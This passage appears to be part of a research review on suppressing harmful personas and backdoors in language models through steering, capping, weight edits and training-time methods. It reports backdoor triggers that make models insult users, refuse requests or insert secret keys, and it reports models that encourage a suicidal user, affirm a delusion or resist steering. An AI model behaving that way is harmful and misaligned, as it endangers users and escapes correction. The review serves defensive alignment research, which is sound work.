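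The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause. The difference in measures probably explains some of it, since reckless advice that isn't malicious could count against Nadaf's model but not against OpenAI's. OpenAI also had the advantage that it chose its feature by looking at what had changed in the misaligned models, whereas Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

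The type of edit may be more important still. Projecting out a direction can remove only what is there. To see how much this limits it, we can convert Nadaf's rates to log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Removing the subspace lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, which is a drop of 0.59 in log-odds, from −0.95 to −1.54. Reaching a rate of 1%, or log-odds of −4.60, would require a drop of 3.65, about six times as large. If the persona component started at 1 and affected the log-odds linearly, it would have to fall to about −5 to reach that rate. Projection only takes the component to 0, but subtraction could take it lower. However, the model may never have had such activations in training, so it might become incoherent before the rate fell that far.

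Adding a helpful feature has no such limit. If the assistant feature lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4, it offsets harm from any source, including directions that nobody has found. But whatever produces the harm may still be active. In this simple picture, a prompt that raised the log-odds by 4 would bring the harmful answers back at their original rate. Testing steered models with persona jailbreaks would show whether this happens, since such prompts strongly activate the toxic persona feature.

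### Capping an ordinary model

The best evidence that steering can reduce harm with little loss of capability comes from activation capping, but the models tested had no harmful persona trained in. Lu and colleagues kept the activations of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from falling below the Assistant's usual level on the Assistant Axis.

The test of the cap used 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. A 60% reduction from those jailbreak rates would leave about 26% to 35% of responses harmful, far more than without the jailbreak.

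The reduction came with almost no loss of performance on the four tests of ability mentioned earlier, which contained 171 to 1,400 problems each, and some settings slightly improved scores. The models may have lost ability elsewhere, but the tests cover much of what people use an assistant for. Capping along the first principal component of the roles, which points in a similar direction, was less effective against the jailbreaks, so even a small difference in direction matters.

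Lu and colleagues also studied models that leave the Assistant persona without a jailbreak. They had other language models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding conversations kept the models near the Assistant persona, but conversations about emotional problems, or about whether AI is conscious, moved them steadily away.

In one such conversation, the user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a user who was hinting at suicide. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen questioned the user's theory, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are single examples, and a real user would have replied differently to the capped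 model, but they show the cap working when the user was not trying to provoke harm.

Capping can also change what the model does in a role without making it drop the role. In a third conversation, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider trading. The capped model still played the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused.

It is unclear whether capping would work on an instilled persona. The models Lu and colleagues studied had drifted away from a well-behaved Assistant, so moving them back was enough. After harmful fine-tuning, the Assistant itself may give reckless advice. Capping raises only values that fall below a threshold on the axis, so it may help if the harmful persona sits below that threshold but will do nothing if it sits above.

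Two findings suggest that the first case is more likely, at least in some models. Harmful fine-tuning made the assistant feature in GPT-4o less active, and Nadaf's persona subspace overlaps substantially with the Assistant Axis. A direct test would be to cap a model organism's activations at a threshold taken from the original model and measure how often it gives misaligned answers.

### What subtraction costs

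*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) measured how answers deteriorate as steering gets stronger. The researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by editing the residual stream at one layer. They used directions for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and chronically helpless ones, and computed each direction as a difference between average activations. A judge model scored 200 answers per persona for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

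Subtracting an extreme persona's direction reduced the model's coherence only at steering strengths higher than suppression required, whereas adding the direction made coherence collapse suddenly at a fairly low strength. One possible reason is that subtraction moves the model towards neutral answers, which it has often produced before. The result suggests that steering can suppress a harmful persona without making the model incoherent, as long as someone can tell when the steering is strong enough.

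The usual benchmarks may not show this loss of coherence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores stayed within 0.5% of their original level for every persona except hallucination, even at doses where the written answers were incoherent. Choosing the right option doesn't require a model to write a coherent paragraph. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly, and only at doses higher than those where coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, didn't track coherence reliably either. A developer who checked only these measures could easily choose too high a dose.

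In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) measured suppression and benchmark scores together. The table shows their results for ordinary steering in Llama 3.1 8B. Trait scores run from 0 to 100, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Trait | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 → 58.7 | 68.3 → 68.7 | 77.1 → 74.9 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 → 79.1 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 77.1 → 77.3 |
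| Sycophancy | 92.1 → 53.7 | 68.3 → 68.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |

The largest loss was 2.2 points, on GSM8K after the researchers suppressed the evil trait. A loss this small may not mean much, because Lu and colleagues saw scores fall by 2% to 3% just from switching to different software for running their models.

The more serious problem is that steering left most of each trait in place. It removed 39% of the evil score, 42% of the sycophancy score and only 19% of the hallucination score. Llama normally scores 0 for evil, so something, probably a prompt, must have raised its starting score to 95.4. The test therefore covers a persona the model takes on temporarily, and one trained into it could respond differently.

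Perin and colleagues found larger losses on general benchmarks from Steer2Edit, an existing method that, unlike ordinary steering, converts a steering direction into a permanent change to the weights. It nearly eliminated the evil trait in Llama, with a score of 0.13, but reduced MMLU scores by about four to six points across the three traits. When suppression barely lowers benchmark scores, this may therefore be partly because the suppression is incomplete.

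### Editing a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that steering makes text incoherent because the residual stream carries much information unrelated to the persona, and a direction computed from it includes some of that information. Stronger steering then amplifies the unrelated part as well.

Researchers looked for the parts of the model that add the persona to the residual stream. In Qwen, the persona direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention block in layer 20, and then stayed about the same to the end. In Llama, the sharp turn came at layer 14. Steering the output of these attention layers brought out the personas strongly, while steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

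An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads contribute. If pᵢ is head i's contribution to the persona direction and p is the total for the layer, the researchers score each head by

sᵢ = pᵢ·p

The scores add up to p·p, so each is a share of the squared length of the persona direction. For example, if two heads contribute (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the persona direction is (2, 0) and the scores are 3 and 1, so the first head accounts for three quarters of its squared length. The second entries cancel out, so they don't affect the scores. In both models, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas.

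Steering only those three heads changed the persona with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues compared the coherence of answers at the same level of trait expression. This is fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength, because a weak edit can preserve coherence just by having little effect on the persona.

This approach looks promising for suppression, but the researchers tested it on models that had no harmful persona trained in, and they describe its main benefit as bringing traits out with less damage. They call the parts it edits "Style Modulation Heads" because these mostly affect style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions. Editing them might therefore make a reckless adviser sound careful while it still recommends the same investment.

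Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five attention heads, and their results are some evidence that editing heads can also change harmful content. But their method requires running the original model alongside the harmful one, and a developer who has the original could usually use it instead.

### When the model recovers from steering

A steered model can sometimes return to what it would have written without steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while using sparse autoencoder features to steer them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge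 model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The model only partly recovered, as its second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses it restarted and improved. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Steering with directions computed from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate in the large model, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features. The researchers can't say whether the effect comes from the model's size, design or training. They counted only explicit recoveries, so they would have missed any response that returned to the subject without marking the change.

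Much of this seems to be a reaction to the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. With steering on, it corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded. But the text doesn't explain everything, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a natural correction than when the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length.

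Twenty-six features seem to contribute to the model's ability to recover after going off-topic. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, while setting random features to zero did not reduce restarts. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering, so it might resist both. A rough estimate of the effect starts with a model that gives misaligned answers 27.9% of the time, and assumes that steering would suppress all of them if the model never recovered. If the model recovers in 3.8% of those cases, about 1.1% of its answers will still be misaligned. If it recovers in 14.8% of them, about 4.1% will be. An extra 1.1 percentage points would hardly matter if steering left 17.7% of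 answers misaligned anyway, but it would more than double a remaining rate of 1%.

These figures are probably pessimistic for persona suppression, because McKenzie and colleagues added features unrelated to the question, which produced obvious errors for the model to correct. Steering against a reckless adviser should produce a sensible answer, so there may be no error to make the model start again. Recovery was also most common at strengths slightly below the one that spoiled most answers, and stronger steering produced repetitive text instead. Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the two models in which Lu and colleagues tested capping, and any resistance there didn't prevent the large fall in harmful responses.

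The risk may be greater for a harmful persona trained into the weights. Under steering, such a model could begin with careful advice and then replace it with harmful advice, as if correcting a mistake, just as the ordinary model corrects a digression about body positions. Developers could check for this by reading complete steered answers, since a test that scores only the first few sentences would miss harmful advice that comes later.

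## Can the persona be cut from the weights or kept from forming?

Steering a model while it runs leaves the harmful persona in its weights, so the persona comes back when somebody turns the steering off. Anyone who downloads an open model can do that. A developer could avoid this by editing the weights after training to remove the persona, or by changing the training so that it never forms. Weight edits have worked well against backdoors but much less well against personas.

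### Removing a backdoor

Kim, Lampos and Drayson tested NEEDLE, their method for editing weights, on six backdoors in each of two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each backdoor's trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a line stating the current year. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model answer "You are stupid!", refuse a harmless request with a fixed sentence, or insert a secret key into code.

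Averaged over the six backdoors, the trigger produced the attacker's output 99.5% of the time in Gemma before the edit and 1.67% after it. In Qwen, the rate fell from 99.08% to 5%. Both models lost less than 1% of their general ability on average. After fine-tuning on 100 clean examples instead, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. A stronger retraining method lowered Gemma's rate to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its general ability and its rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points.

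NEEDLE first computes a direction b by comparing responses with and without the trigger. Just removing b from the weights disables most backdoors, but it also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The table shows this for the backdoor that makes the model insult the user when "BadMagic" appears.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger still works, plain removal | 5.5% | 2.5% |
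| Trigger still works, refusal protected | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Change in harmful responses, plain removal | +14.0 points | +12.8 points |
| Change in harmful responses, refusal protected | +5.8 points | +4.0 points |

The earlier example, with backdoor direction b = (1,0,0) and activation h = (2.5,0.5,1), shows how removing a backdoor can weaken refusals. Suppose the model refuses when an activation has a large enough component along r = (0.6,0.8,0). For h, that component is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.9. Projecting out b leaves (0,0.5,1), whose component along r is only 0.4. Because b and r have a cosine of 0.6, the edit removes most of the refusal signal along with the backdoor.

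NEEDLE gets rid of b by moving the activation only at right angles to refusal. It first takes away the part of b that lies along r:

u = b − (r·b)r = (1,0,0) − 0.6(0.6,0.8,0) = (0.64,−0.48,0)

It then subtracts just enough of u to bring the component along b to zero:

h ← h − ((b·h)/‖u‖²)u

Here b·h is 2.5 and ‖u‖² is 0.64, so the result is (2.5,0.5,1) − (2.5,−1.875,0) = (0,2.375,1). The new vector has no component along b and still scores 0.8 × 2.375 = 1.9 on refusal. To make the change permanent, NEEDLE applies the same formula to the output matrices, with W in place of h and bᵀW in place of b·h.

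The protected edit has to be larger than plain projection because it also changes the second entry, by 1.875, which plain projection would leave alone. If the cosine between b and refusal is c, the protected edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as plain projection, or 1.25 times in this example. If b lay entirely along refusal, u would be zero and no such edit would exist. This probably explains why NEEDLE did worst on the backdoors whose output is a refusal. Those backdoors still worked up to 6.5% of the time in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen.

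Protecting a single refusal direction isn't enough. In Gemma, it reduced the rise in harmful responses only from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four directions reduced it to 6.7 points, and correcting for how each edit disturbs later layers brought it to 5.8. The backdoor direction had an average cosine of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction, but 0.40 with the four-dimensional refusal subspace. This may partly explain why Ong and colleagues couldn't predict effects on refusals from similarity to one refusal direction.

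In Qwen, the rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points over the six backdoors, but this was entirely due to one backdoor, where the rate fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. Over the other five, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

NEEDLE also requires the trigger to be known already. Kim, Lampos and Drayson did not test whether a removed backdoor can return after later fine-tuning or renewed poisoning, which they leave to future work.

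Removing one direction from the weights also suppresses backdoors in image classifiers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied 33 models that assign any image with a trigger pattern to a class the attacker chose. These models split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the same images with and without the trigger, then removed that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The attacks' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

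Every attack but one fell below 5%. The exception was a pattern blended into the whole image, which a model may have to detect with different features in different patches. Subtracting the direction at one layer while the model ran restored the correct class for 54% of triggered images, compared with 65% after the weight edit, although the researchers hadn't tuned the steering. They don't propose the method as a defence, because a real defender wouldn't know the trigger.

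### Three edits that left the persona in place

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tried three ways to cut the reckless persona out of the weights of Qwen2.5 14B, and none worked. Nadaf measured only the change in M, the preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, and didn't have the edited models write answers for a judge.

The first attempt tried to remove a model's general tendency to behave badly (broad misalignment) while keeping its ability to portray a bad character on request. If the two were separable, broad misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability. Instead, the ability fell slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance. The test wasn't very sensitive, so a separable tendency could still exist.

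Nadaf's second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made in the three published model organisms. This component made up only 0.3% of the total change, measured by squared size, and removing it did not reduce broad misalignment in any of the three.

The third edit removed the persona subspace from the model's output matrices, using essentially the plain weight edit described earlier. Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses. The misaligned preference returned at a dose of 0.15, the same dose as in the unedited model, and then rose about 21% faster than in that model as the dose increased further.

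This dose test is hard to interpret because the edit stops layers from writing along the persona directions but doesn't stop later layers from reading them. A vector added from outside still reaches those later layers, so we would expect the behaviour to return at about the usual dose even if the model could no longer produce the persona by itself.

Two other results are better evidence that the edit failed. When Nadaf re-extracted the persona subspace from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear. In a single test, a prompt that invited bad behaviour also raised M above the threshold Nadaf used to define a return.

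### Why the backdoor was easier to remove

Each backdoor that Kim, Lampos and Drayson removed has one fixed output. When they converted the backdoor directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the inserted key. The signal can also be extremely strong, as at layer 30 of Gemma, where the trigger for the insult moved activations by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. A reckless adviser persona has no fixed output, and it has to affect answers about medicine, money and sport in different ways.

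Backdoors that output a set sentence may work differently from those that change how a model writes, and NEEDLE has only been tried on the first kind. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of several models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the trigger for French, and so did removing the backdoors that change letter case. Training on clean text had no such effect. But the backdoors that output "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

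A known trigger also makes the right direction much easier to find. Researchers can give the faulty model the same request with and without the trigger, keeping nearly everything else the same. A persona that is always present can't be switched off this way. Nadaf took the direction from the original model, before the harmful persona existed.

How well removing a direction suppresses misaligned answers can depend heavily on where the direction came from. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on a Qwen2.5 32B model that had been fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, projecting directions out of its activations while it ran. Removing the model's own persona direction, computed from its misaligned and aligned answers, reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but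 made the answers less coherent. A persona direction from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the behaviour. A direction built without any misaligned model left the rate at 27.3%, although that edit acted only at the last layer.

Nadaf's further explanation is that a persona shows up in the activations along different directions from those in which training changes the weights. Suppose an early layer writes the persona along (0,0,1), and a later layer that nobody edits turns (0,0,1) into (1,0,0). We would find the persona along b = (1,0,0), but removing b from the early layer's weights would change nothing, because that layer never wrote along b. Nadaf found that the directions used for the weight edits overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. NEEDLE may avoid some of this problem because it edits many layers and uses a separate direction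 for each.

Some of the contrast may also come from how the researchers tested their edits. Kim, Lampos and Drayson counted how often the trigger still worked, whereas Nadaf tried to bring the behaviour back. Adding the backdoor direction to the activations of a model edited with NEEDLE might bring the insults back too. Betley and colleagues made models that fall between these two cases, becoming broadly misaligned only when a trigger is present. Using NEEDLE on such a model would show whether a known trigger is enough to make a whole persona removable.

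### Projecting the persona out during training

Prevention has worked better than removal in Nadaf's experiments. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, so the model could not use those directions while it learned. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% (0 of 2,100 answers across three training runs). Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, though this is the same weak control as before.

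The persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, so the edit might have worked by disturbing the Assistant persona in general. Nadaf checked this by removing only the part of the subspace at right angles to the Assistant direction, and the rate was still 0%. Misalignment also did not appear after a second pass through the training data. This is encouraging because softer methods can fail at that point. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), cited by Nadaf, penalised features linked to misalignment during training, but the misalignment came back on the second pass.

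The same edit also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data. The rate at which it gave the kind of bad advice it had been trained on fell from 90% without the edit to zero with it. Nadaf had decided in advance that a fall of more than five points would count as a failure.

It does no harm if the edit stops a model from learning bad advice, and a developer who knew that all of the data was bad could simply not train on it. But it is unclear whether the edit would also block useful learning from data that is only partly bad. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same edit learned its task fully, which is a good sign. However, Nadaf measured task learning with the same alignment scores used to measure misalignment, so the result is not independent evidence. Nadaf also didn't test the protected model's general abilities, and can't rule out that the edit removed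 its capacity to represent characters of any kind.

Restricting the weights during training did much less. In one experiment, when Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing two kinds of output matrix along the persona directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This fits the idea that training writes the persona in other directions.

Nadaf then looked for those other directions in the weight changes shared by the three model organisms, and prevented a new fine-tuning run from using them. The judged rate of misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. When the model was asked to portray a bad character, its preference for a convincing portrayal fell from 9.31 to 3.50 units of log-probability. A random restriction left that preference at 9.56, so blocking these particular directions would make a model worse at writing villains.

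### Steering during training can backfire

Subtracting the harmful direction during training can have the opposite effect from projecting it out. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it while fully fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice. They then removed the steering and measured how often the models gave misaligned answers, averaging the results over three training runs.

| Steering during training | 7B model | 32B model |
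|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Away from the persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Along a random direction | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) | 12.0% |

Nadaf's figure for the smaller model, an increase from 24% to 51%, comes from the first run alone, but the rate increased in every run at both model sizes. Random directions lowered the rate, so the increase can't come from disturbing the activations in general.

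Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the harmful data would normally teach the model to raise its component along the persona direction from 0 to 2. If we subtract 2 during training, the model has to produce 4 to fit the data equally well, and it will still produce 4 after we remove the steering. The table applies this simple reasoning to the other edits.

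| Edit during training | Component the model learns to produce | Component after the edit, during training | Component in use, without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Add 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a direction is projected out, anything the model produces along it disappears, so producing more would not reduce the training loss. But training can also use other directions, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. Drake and Eberstadt think the effect depends on the data, and that blocking the persona helps when it is only a shortcut, as with insecure code. They found that keeping fine-tuning at right angles to a persona direction reduced emergent misalignment, which fits the difference between projecting a direction out and subtracting it.

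In preventative steering (the third row of the table), developers add the harmful direction during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The added direction already supplies the harmful trait, so the model is less likely to learn it from the training.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited this method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination, and added the matching direction at one layer with strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had been taught. At the highest strength, these were the scores that remained:

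| Trait score after preventative steering | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

So the method only partly prevented either trait. One reason may be that a single direction at a single layer supplies only some of what the model would learn from the data. The researchers also chose the layer for the 14B model by taking the one used in the smaller Qwen model and scaling for depth, without checking whether another layer would work better.

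Steering sometimes affected refusals more than the behaviour it targeted. As steering against hallucination increased from 0 to 3, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a set of tests for unsafe behaviour, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama. Most of this drop came while hallucination scores were still above 96%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, so Tang and colleagues suggest the steering may mostly have counteracted that damage.

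These side effects made the models safer, but developers can't count on that. With steering against sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench rose slightly in Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while the score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% on another. Coherence held steady, and general knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points as steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only these would have seen no problem. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small shifts are uncertain, but the large drops in the hallucination experiments appeared in all three models.

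### Supplying the whole persona

If a single direction supplies too little of the unwanted trait, a small trained addition to the weights might supply more. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attach this adapter to the original model and freeze it, then train a second adapter on the real data, which contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

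Their experiments also measure whether the model still learns something useful, a question Nadaf's projection left open. In one, the training data gives dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. The plain inoculation adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting, a simpler method that instructs the model to misbehave during training and then drops the instruction. The model learned to use French about as well with either method.

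Across nine such experiments, the plain adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model learned less of the wanted ones than it did with prompting or preventative steering. Riché and colleagues made two variants that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter. These kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. On average, the three versions offered better trade-offs than the other methods, although the results are too uncertain to say by how much. Projecting out an unwanted subspace during training, a method similar to Nadaf's, did not match the best trade-offs.

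The adapter has to carry the right trait. When Riché and colleagues replaced it with a random adapter of the same size, the result was about the same as ordinary training on the harmful data. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than the right one. However, adapters trained on examples of the unwanted trait from a different set of conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on examples that closely matched the real training data.

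Unlike prompting, the adapter works for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on French written in a cipher that it couldn't write on request beforehand. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. Prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher, but all three kinds of adapter largely did.

Inoculation prompting can also leave an unwanted trait that appears only under certain prompts. Drake and Eberstadt found that it reduced misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.75% to 0%, but when Riché and colleagues tested models trained with inoculation prompts under a range of new system prompts, misalignment returned under some that didn't ask for it. Even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could trigger it, presumably because it resembles the instruction used in training. The plain adapter created no new triggers of this kind in their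 main tests, while the variant that kept the most of the wanted trait created several.

Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor search for other triggers. The auditor held 20 conversations with each model, and the researchers pooled the 50 prompts that had caused the most harm in each model. On this shared set, models trained with the plain adapter were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, since another search might find triggers that this one missed. The method also can't protect against a persona that nobody expected, because a developer has to choose which trait to put into the adapter before training starts.
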